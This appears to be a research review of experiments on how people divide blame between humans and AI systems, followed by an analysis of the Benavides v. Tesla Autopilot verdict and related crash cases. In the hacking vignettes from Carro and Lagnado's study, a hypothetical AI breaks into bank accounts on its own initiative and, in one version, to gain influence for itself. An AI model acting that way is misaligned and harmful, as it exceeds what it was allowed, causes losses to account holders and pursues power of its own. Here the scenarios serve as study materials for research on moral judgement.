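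Two studies measured judgements of both the doctor and an institution. In Krügel's study, participants held both the doctor and the hospital's management more responsible when the adviser was an AI, so responsibility did not shift from one to the other. The effect of a manual mode in Arnestad's study of an AI radiologist looks more like a shift of blame from the institution to the human. Neither study varied how thoroughly the doctor reviewed the AI's work, so it is still unclear whether a more thorough review shifts blame from the hospital to the doctor or reduces it for both.

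Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible. An AI can't be a defendant in a lawsuit, so jurors who blame it have to assign that fault elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested where jurors move that fault in cases about generative AI, none of which involved a hospital. About 36% of the 199 mock jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI. When they learned that they couldn't, some of that fault moved to the victim or to the AI's user, who in a hospital would usually be the doctor. This happened in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation.

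## What explains why the same error is blamed differently?

People blame a machine more than a human for the same error in some experiments and less in others. Four explanations have the most evidence: how free each agent seems to choose its goals or means (perceived autonomy), how able it was to prevent the harm, how much of a mind it seems to have, and how the researchers measured blame. Perceived autonomy fits the most results when a human and a machine act together, but it does not explain why people often blame a machine more when it acts alone. Differences in measurement account for several of the apparent conflicts between experiments.

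People tend to think that a human has more autonomy, ability and mind than a machine does, so the three are easy to confuse. But an agent can have one without another. A conscript under orders has a mind and the ability to prevent a killing by refusing to fire, but little autonomy.

| Explanation | Who should receive more blame | Prediction for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | The agent that seems freer to choose | Little blame for following an instruction, more for choosing the harmful act itself |
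| Ability to prevent the harm | The agent with the better chance of stopping it | More blame than a human where people expect it to do better, less where they don't |
| Perceived mind | The agent that seems better able to think and feel | Less blame than a human, but more if it seems humanlike |
| Measurement | It depends on the question | Different results from the same opinions, for example when people must split 100 points |

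### Swapping the human and the AI

Carro and Lagnado tested whether people judge a human and an AI differently by swapping their roles. In the original version of their bank story, a user called Henry Brown (the instructor) asks a general-purpose AI (the executor) for money, and the AI hacks hundreds of accounts, at a cost of millions of dollars. In the swapped version, the AI is the instructor who asks for money, and Henry is the executor who does the hacking.

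The researchers also varied how much the instructor specified. In some stories the instructor names both the goal (money) and the means (breaking into accounts at a particular bank). In others the instructor asks only for money, and the executor decides to hack the bank. About 55 people read each original version and about 80 read each swapped one. They rated the two agents separately, with these average ratings of blame out of 100:

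| What the instructor specified | Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | Instructor | 87 | 57 |
| Goal and means | Executor | 87 | 47 |
| Goal only | Instructor | 50 | 26 |
| Goal only | Executor | 94 | 74 |

When the instructor specified both the goal and the means, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human was the instructor or the executor. When the executor chose the means, participants blamed the executor more, whether it was the human or the AI. But they gave a human executor 20 points more blame than an AI executor that made the same choice.

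In the goal-only stories, the effects of role and of being human roughly add up. Being the executor added about 46 points, and being human added about 22. If the AI is the executor, it receives 46 − 22 = 24 points more than the human. If the human is the executor, the human receives 46 + 22 = 68 points more than the AI.

A study that used only the original story would therefore suggest that people blame AI more than humans. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment used only that story, with 50 participants, and the AI received 78 points of blame to the user's 45. The swap shows that the AI received more blame because of what it did, even though being an AI reduced its blame. Other studies that compare blame within a human–AI pair may have the same problem if the AI always has the more harmful role.

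The swap is not perfect. An assistant normally does what its user asks, whereas a man whose chatbot tells him to make money can ignore it. Henry the hacker therefore seems freer than the AI hacker, even though they do the same thing. The autonomy explanation is about this difference in freedom, so it may be part of the answer as well as a flaw in the design. The swapped stories are also stranger, since the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, unlike most car crashes and missed diagnoses, so the size of these gaps may not be the same in driving or medicine.

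### Autonomy or a guilty choice?

Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy is the most likely explanation. People may think that an AI following an explicit order had no real alternative, but that a human following the same order could have refused. In the terms of Alicke's culpable control model, the AI's behaviour seems less freely chosen. Consistent with this, blame on the AI executor rose from 47 to 74 when the AI chose to hack the bank instead of being told to.

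A third version of the original story, in which the AI also sets the goal, is harder to explain this way. After Henry mentions his political ambitions, the AI decides that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank to get it. This AI has much more autonomy than one that was asked for money, but participants blamed it about as much (73 compared with 74), and also blamed Henry about as much (49 compared with 50). The AI's rating could have been higher, since a human executor received 94. Perhaps people care only about who chose the harmful act, not who chose the goal behind it.

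The stories are also hard to compare because, when the instructor stops specifying the means, the executor gains freedom and the instructor stops asking for a crime. Henry changes from a "malicious user" into someone who made a vague request. That explains why his blame fell. It may also explain part of the increase for the AI, if people scrutinize the AI more when they no longer have a guilty human to blame.

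The researchers did not measure how autonomous each agent seemed, but they did ask how well each could foresee the outcome. Participants rated the human 10 to 24 points higher than the AI in the same role, though the smallest difference was not reliable. On the path model of blame, an agent that can foresee a harm deserves more blame for it, so foreseeability could explain some of the gap in blame even if autonomy played no part. Participants' own explanations in the first experiment don't settle which factor was responsible. About 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy, 18% a broken norm, and 6% the agent's capabilities.

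A direct test of whether perceived autonomy affects blame would change how autonomous a machine seems and keep everything else the same. *Blaming Humans and Machines* reports an attempt at this, but the descriptions of the AI did not change how autonomous it seemed to participants, so the experiment could not answer the question.

### Did the human make more difference?

Perceived power over the outcome doesn't seem to explain why people blame a human more than an AI. Carro and Lagnado measured it by asking participants how likely the loss would have been without each agent's contribution. In all four comparisons between a human and an AI in the same role, the answers differed by less than 8 points, and none of the differences was reliable, while blame differed by 20 to 40 points.

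Another of their experiments separates blame from counterfactual judgement even more clearly. It added the company that developed the AI to the story in which Henry orders the hack. Without the developer in the story, participants put the chance of the loss happening without Henry at about 24 out of 100. With the developer, they put it at 59, perhaps because they thought somebody else would have misused the AI if Henry hadn't. But they blamed Henry almost equally in both versions, at 87 without the developer and 88 with it.

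However, making a difference is not quite the same as being able to prevent harm, since an AI that can't refuse an order may be essential to a crime and still be unable to stop it. In the studies of manual modes, participants rated whether the person could have changed the outcome by acting differently, which is closer to ability. The option to take over raised both that rating and the blame on the person. The effect of warning signs on blame for drivers also fits an explanation based on ability, because a human driver who had more notice had a better chance of avoiding the crash.

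Other driving studies do not fit an explanation based on ability. Participants gave slightly more blame to drivers who were less able to prevent a crash, and did not reliably excuse a distracted driver for being slow to take over. Ability seems to matter when people ask whether someone had any chance to act, but it does not predict blame well once they think the person should have been better prepared. It also does not explain the gap in blame between the human and the AI in the hacking stories.

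### What happens when there is someone else to blame?

Adding the developer also tested whether people blame an AI only because there is nobody else to blame. When Henry ordered the hack, the developer had found in security tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. When Henry asked only for money, the developer had failed to run adequate tests.

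| Story | Agent | Blame without a developer | Blame with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | Henry | 87 | 88 |
| Henry orders the hack | AI | 47 | 49 |
| Henry asks only for money | Henry | 50 | 36 |
| Henry asks only for money | AI | 74 | 68 |

Participants shifted blame from Henry to the developer only when Henry had not asked for a crime. The 13-point fall in Henry's blame may understate this effect, because the new story also gave participants a reason to criticise him. He went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. The AI's rating changed little in either story.

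If people see an AI as a product of its developer's decisions, telling them about those decisions should make the AI seem less autonomous and reduce its blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that information about the developer did make the AI seem less in control. But blame on the AI did not clearly fall, which is a problem for the autonomy explanation. Participants seem to have blamed the developer in addition to the AI.

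The researchers also conclude that a new human in the story affects only the ratings of other humans. Their last experiment casts doubt on this. It split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate software tool, which carried it out. No new person appeared, but Henry's blame in the goal-only story fell from 50 to 28, a larger drop than when the developer appeared. The language model received 70 points and the tool 79. An innocent user may look less important as the number of other parties grows, whether they are people or machines.

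### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) ran four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, in which each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was always a person, and the other was either a second person or an AI. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details. Unlike the hacking stories, these stories did not indicate which member was at fault.

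Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the human the study focused on). Some imagined being that human, and others judged someone else.

| Study | Mistake | Person judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | Falsified information | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
| 2 | Filing error | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
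| 3 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

An AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by 7 to 14 points. (A table in the paper gives the largest increase as 14 points, but the averages in the text imply 13.) The seriousness of the mistake made no reliable difference. Participants in the fourth study took more responsibility themselves when their teammate was an AI. They still took less than they gave to someone else, which fits people's usual tendency to shift blame away from themselves.

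Participants assigned less responsibility to an AI teammate than to a human one, but the AI's share could still be larger than their own. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate put their own share at 48, so the AI received slightly more than half.

Participants in the second study also rated how autonomous each team member was. The human's rating, minus the teammate's, was 17.6 points higher when the teammate was an AI. Among participants with the same kind of team, each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, or about 44% of the total effect of 12.2 points, so the remaining 6.8 points must come from something else.

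In the fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether perceived mind explained the effect. Participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the human colleague scored 4.6 to 5.0. But participants who rated the teammate higher did not reliably hold it more responsible, so perceived mind did not account for the effect.

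This favours autonomy over mind as the explanation, but the two were measured differently. Participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, on the same kind of sliding scale, dividing points between the same two parties. Someone who had moved the responsibility slider towards the human may have moved the autonomy slider the same way to be consistent. The questions about mind used a different scale and concerned only the teammate. No study measured both beliefs, so it is unclear how much of autonomy's advantage comes from the question format.

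The researchers call the effect "AI-induced human responsibility", which suggests that people hold a human more responsible when the human works with an AI. Their results can't show this, because participants divided responsibility between the two partners on a single scale. On such a scale, the human's share can rise mostly because participants blame a machine partner less than a human one. In the first study by Awad and colleagues, where this happened, the human's share would have risen from 50 to 59, about as much as in the lending studies. Participants in the lending studies may also have blamed the AI less without blaming its human teammate more. Participants rated Krügel's physicians independently and did hold them more responsible when the adviser was an AI, but only by the equivalent of 3 points.

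### Everyday decisions with an AI

*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) seems to contradict the lending studies. The researchers asked 321 people about the outcomes of decisions that a human and an AI had made together, varying whether the outcome was good or bad and whether participants took the perspective of the person involved or of an observer. Overall, participants were more likely to assign greater responsibility to the AI.

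The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Brailsford and colleagues compared the AI with the person it worked with, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who worked with an AI with one who worked with a colleague. As the first lending study shows, an AI can receive more than half of the responsibility and still receive less than a colleague would. The hacking stories show another way both findings can hold. When the AI chose the harmful means, it received more blame than the user but less than a human who made the same choice.

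Including good outcomes might also raise the AI's average. In Longin's study, participants held the driver's AI assistant much more responsible for avoiding a crash than for failing to prevent one. The setting could matter too. A bank employee has formal duties that someone using an AI at home doesn't, and people may assume that managers limit what a bank's AI can do. If that assumption explains the difference, it would support the autonomy explanation, but neither study varied the setting.

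The bail experiments in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* count against that explanation more directly. Participants blamed human and AI agents to a similar degree, whether the agent advised a judge or made the decision itself. If people generally see an AI as less free than a human, they should have blamed the AI less in both roles. They did, however, praise AI decision-makers less than human judges.

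### Does a humanlike mind attract blame?

In most of these experiments, researchers measured how much of a mind participants saw in a machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, also tried to change how much they saw. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories, based on real incidents, about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as giving high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point of perceived mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

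In the second study, half of the stories described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. The 163 participants rated this AI as having more of a mind than the plain version (3.0 compared with 2.3) and as more at fault, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They did not like, trust or fear it any more, so the extra blame probably did not come from a change in their general attitude to it.

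A third study, with 101 people, gave a video-recommending AI a name and a love of the guitar, and participants again assigned more responsibility to the AI. But the study also described the AI as aware of its situation and able to "make intentional decisions", which is close to a definition of autonomy. So the result can't show that people blamed the AI because it seemed to have a mind rather than because it seemed free to choose.

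Like Dawtry and Callan's experiments, Joo's studies compare one machine with another, so they can't explain why people blame a machine more or less than a person. Even the humanlike versions received less blame than the people and organisations in the story. The two sets of results also differ on which part of a mind matters. In Joo's first study, a machine's apparent ability to feel was a stronger predictor of blame than its apparent ability to plan and decide. But in Dawtry and Callan's experiments, calling a machine a robot raised blame without making it seem more able to feel.

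*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) drew on 36 studies and found that humanlike behaviour is among the things that lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. Few of those studies measured perceived moral agency directly, and the review treated blame as one sign of it. The review is therefore weak evidence that people blame a machine because they see it as a moral agent.

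The mind explanation fits two findings poorly. Mara's participants blamed the mushroom app heavily while doubting that it had a mind, and their ratings of blame and mind were unrelated. People also usually blame cars that drive alone more than human drivers.

### How the measurement changes the result

Joo's three studies also show that the form of the question can affect the conclusion. When the AI seemed more humanlike, participants assigned the company less responsibility in the first and third studies, which asked them to divide 100% between the parties. In the second study, participants rated each party independently, and no one's blame fell. Ratings of the other parties tended to rise, though not reliably.

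The company's share of the blame may therefore have dropped because the shares had to add up to a fixed total. The evidence for a drop in the third study is also weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On a conventional two-sided test, a difference as large as the drop in the company's blame would arise by chance about 9% of the time. These results are not enough to conclude that a company can escape blame by giving its AI a name and a personality.

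The effect can occur even when participants don't have to divide a fixed total of blame. McManus and colleagues found that blame shifted from people to companies whether participants divided it or rated each agent independently. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate the agents independently in every experiment, so a fixed total can't explain their gaps of 20 to 40 points.

Average blame ratings can also hide disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. In three studies with 1,153 participants, *Blaming Humans and Machines* found that people who considered AI a suitable target of blame blamed it as much as they blamed other parties, while the rest chose not to blame it. An average rating of 50 for a machine may therefore combine one group at 80 with another near 0. Making the AI's decision less fair or more harmful increased blame on its designers and users, but had little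 or no effect on blame for the AI.

Other data are consistent with such a split. In the hacking stories where Henry or the AI carried out explicit orders, ratings of the AI had a standard deviation of 33, almost twice the 17 for Henry. Part of this difference arises because Henry's average rating was close to the top of the scale, which left less room for ratings to vary. Participants in the lending studies also disagreed more when the teammate was an AI.

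The use of written stories may also matter. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined 12 studies in which people assigned responsibility to a partner, either an artificial agent or a human who performed equally well. People assigned less responsibility to the artificial agent, by about half a standard deviation. This difference appeared in online studies in which people imagined the interaction, but it was not statistically reliable in laboratory studies with a real-time partner.

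Every online study in that comparison used an imagined interaction and every laboratory study a real one, so either the setting or the realism could explain the difference. The responsibility ratings covered both credit and blame. Still, the result raises the possibility that people who only read about an AI rely on a general idea that machines don't bear responsibility, while people who work with one pay more attention to what it did.

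### Which explanation fits best?

Perceived autonomy fits the widest range of results from cases in which a human and a machine act together. It fits people's leniency towards an AI that carries out an order, the human's larger share in the lending teams, and the greater responsibility assigned to Liu and Li's legal AI as it took over more of the analysis. It could also explain why Awad's participants blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human than when it drove alone, if they assumed that the human was in charge. Meier and colleagues found that when a human and a machine worked independently, people blamed whichever had broken a norm. This fits too, since nobody was directing the machine.

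Blame seems to depend on whether the agent itself chose the harmful act, not on how autonomous it is in general. This narrow version of the explanation fits best. It would explain why the AI that wanted power received no more blame than the AI that was asked for money. It might also explain why people blamed a machine that wrongly overrode a human driver almost as much as a human who wrongly overrode the machine, since in both cases the agent that intervened had chosen to. But it can't explain why a human who chose to hack the bank still received 20 points more blame than an AI that chose to.

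The largest gap in the explanation concerns machines that act alone. If people see a machine as no freer than a human, they should never blame it more, but participants in most of the experiments on sole drivers did. Ability to prevent the harm is a better candidate explanation, because people may expect a machine to react faster than a human could. The experiment with stronger and weaker warnings supports this. But Franklin's participants thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake in the same situation, and Zhou and colleagues found that people generally rate artificial partners as less competent than humans who perform equally well. These findings fit the explanation only if people expect less of machines overall but more of them in an emergency, which is possible but untested.

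Perceived mind explains the least. It helps explain why one machine receives more blame than another, but the lending studies found no sign that it explains why machines and people are blamed differently. Differences in how studies measure blame explain why some findings appear to conflict, including much of the disagreement over whether an AI reduces the blame others receive. They can't explain why people who read about the same act and rated each agent separately blamed the human more.

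## Do real juries divide blame as the experiments predict?

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be lenient toward a manufacturer whenever the human driver had also made a mistake. The most important test so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which fits the prediction. But it also ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, which does not seem lenient. Few other juries have divided the fault in such a crash, because Tesla has settled many of the lawsuits and the best-known criminal cases ended in pleas.

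### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), five weeks before the verdict. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, with Autopilot steering. Autopilot limits its own speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

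The crash resembles a missed intervention. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed only a visual alert. McGee, whose job was to supervise it, was looking at the floor. He acknowledged he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover that distance in about 11 seconds, so he had much more time to react than the operators in many handover stories.

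However, the roles are less clear than in an experiment. McGee controlled the speed while the car steered, so neither was plainly the primary driver. He was also overriding one of the car's safety limits, which Hank never does in the missed-intervention stories.

### Two accounts of the driver's mistake

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) called McGee "reckless in the extreme" and argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. McGee's own statements helped Tesla's case. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. About a minute before impact, the car had displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

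The victims' side agreed that McGee had failed to do his job as a driver, but argued that Tesla should have designed the car with drivers like him in mind. They said it had three defects: Autopilot worked on a road that the owner's manual said it was not meant for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it did not brake for a vehicle parked outside the car's lane.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

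Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, said McGee had become complacent and assumed that the car would make up for his lapses. She conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. She also had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, although the US road safety regulator had called the name misleading.

Beckers's participants rarely took human limits into account when they judged a distracted driver. At trial, lawyers have time to explain those limits and to argue that the manufacturer should have planned for them. The driver's complacency then becomes a reason to blame the company, whether or not it excuses the driver.

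### The verdict and the appeal

The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million total, or about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

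According to Tesla's motion, Florida law allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only if it showed a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. The jurors therefore seem to have judged Tesla's conduct very harshly even though they held McGee twice as responsible for the crash, which the percentages alone would not show.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending as of the latest update, in July 2026, to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and no ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

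The division of fault could also affect the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't face punitive damages when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Tesla argues that Florida law at least caps punitive damages at three times the compensation the company owes after the reduction for the driver's fault. Under that cap, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to the driver would save the company about $5.2 million.

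The table applies that reading to the same $129 million in losses, using the jury's division of fault and three divisions that the experiments imply.

| Source of the division | Driver's share | Compensation from Tesla | Maximum punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, Study 5 | 51% | $63 million | $190 million | $253 million |
| Awad and colleagues, Study 2 | 57% | $55 million | $166 million | $222 million |
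| The *Benavides* jury | 67% | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Avery, handovers | 85% | $19 million | $58 million | $77 million |

If the court accepts Tesla's argument, modest leniency towards manufacturers could therefore save one tens of millions of dollars in a single case. Tesla has not benefited so far, because Bloom left the full $200 million in place.

### Was the jury lenient towards Tesla?

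McGee's 67% share of the fault was larger than Awad's averages imply and smaller than Avery's. It doesn't show that the jury was biased against the human, because unbiased jurors might also have put two-thirds of the fault on him. He was speeding, reaching for a phone and running a stop sign, while Hank's only mistake was to stay in his lane after his brakes failed. Detecting leniency towards the machine would require a jury's verdict on the same crash with a second human in place of Autopilot, and no such case exists.

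The verdict also doesn't show how strongly jurors blamed each party. A jury's percentages must add up to 100, so Tesla's share could be low either because jurors excused the company or because they were so critical of McGee.

The jurors were also judging a different kind of error from the one in Awad's stories, where the machine makes a mistake while driving. The claims against Tesla concerned decisions its staff had made years earlier about where Autopilot would work, how it would monitor drivers and what warnings to give. Some of Awad's participants rated the company instead of the car and gave similar answers, but they had read nothing about how the company designed or sold the car.

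Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that autonomous driving was basically a solved problem. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his decision to buy the car. Judge Bloom had dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty, according to the law firm WSHB. Jurors still heard some of Musk's statements.

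Tesla argued that this evidence, together with evidence about other crashes and its handling of the car's data, had turned the jury against it. Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reported the company's complaint that references to Musk had misled jurors. Tesla's argument fits Alicke's culpable control model, which predicts that people who dislike a party will see it as more of a cause. If Tesla is right, the jury would have given the company less than 33% of the fault on the facts of the crash alone. That would support Awad's finding about how people judge a bare story, but it would also suggest that a trial can counteract that tendency.

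Marketing and design evidence can bias jurors, but it is also relevant to whether Tesla could foresee that drivers would rely on Autopilot too much. Mock jurors in the radiology experiments also changed their verdicts when they learned more about an AI's performance, and some of those changes were reasonable.

### The cases that juries never see

Tesla has avoided several other trials by settling. In June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in Arizona that killed a pedestrian and involved its more advanced Full Self-Driving software (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash had prompted a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

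In September, Tesla settled another lawsuit, over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a dispute much like the one in *Benavides*. The plaintiffs said that Tesla's advertising had led Mendoza Martinez to trust Autopilot too much, while Tesla said that he had ignored its warnings. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and had allowed the case to go to trial. The terms are confidential, so the settlement doesn't show how either side valued the driver's share of the fault.

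Settlements make the remaining verdicts unrepresentative. A company has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, so the cases that reach a jury may be those in which the driver looks especially bad. *Benavides* fits this pattern. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, and the company may have been confident because the driver admitted that he wasn't looking. If so, juries might put less than 67% of the fault on the driver in a more typical case. Lawyers' choice of cases can have the opposite effect, because lawyers who are paid only if they win tend to turn down weak claims against manufacturers.

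In 2023, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking and that the jury put no blame on Tesla. The driver's own side brought that lawsuit, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo had no part in driving the Tesla. Jurors may be less willing to make a manufacturer pay when the money would go to the person who misused the car. The two trials also differed in their evidence and claims, so they can't show how much the victims' innocence mattered.

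### When prosecutors charge the driver

The human has fared worse in criminal cases than in *Benavides*. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. An Arizona county attorney had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, so no jury weighed her inattention against Uber's decisions.

In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023.

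In both cases, only the human received a criminal punishment, as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. But a criminal court cannot assign someone a 33% share of the blame. Prosecutors must decide separately whether they can prove each defendant guilty, and proving that a driver was careless is usually easier than proving that a company committed a crime. We can therefore infer little from their decisions about how they would have divided the blame, and nothing about how jurors would have. Neither driver went to prison, perhaps because the courts saw the machine's part in the crash as a reason for leniency, or just because both had agreed to a plea.

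### Do manufacturers face too little pressure?

Awad's argument for regulation requires both that drivers receive the larger share of the fault and that manufacturers therefore have too little reason to make their cars safer. *Benavides* is evidence against the second claim. Even without punitive damages, Tesla would owe over $42 million for a crash in which the driver admitted that he could have stopped in time. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concluded that the company's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. Tesla's later settlements are consistent with that, although it had also settled similar cases before the verdict.

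The *Benavides* verdict could easily be an outlier, and it might not survive appeal. In 2025, a Florida state appeals court ruled out punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla argues that the evidence on that point was essentially the same in both cases. Tesla's supporters also think the *Benavides* verdict puts too much pressure on manufacturers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the Eleventh Circuit to reject what it sees as a new duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, argues instead that punitive damages finally make a company pay for overselling its technology.

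The jury did roughly what Awad's team thought would require federal rules. It held a manufacturer responsible for failing to design around a driver's foreseeable mistakes, much as the crashworthiness rules made manufacturers responsible for injuries inside the car. If the appeals court decides that juries may not do this, Awad's case for federal rules will be stronger, even if jurors turn out not to be lenient towards machines.
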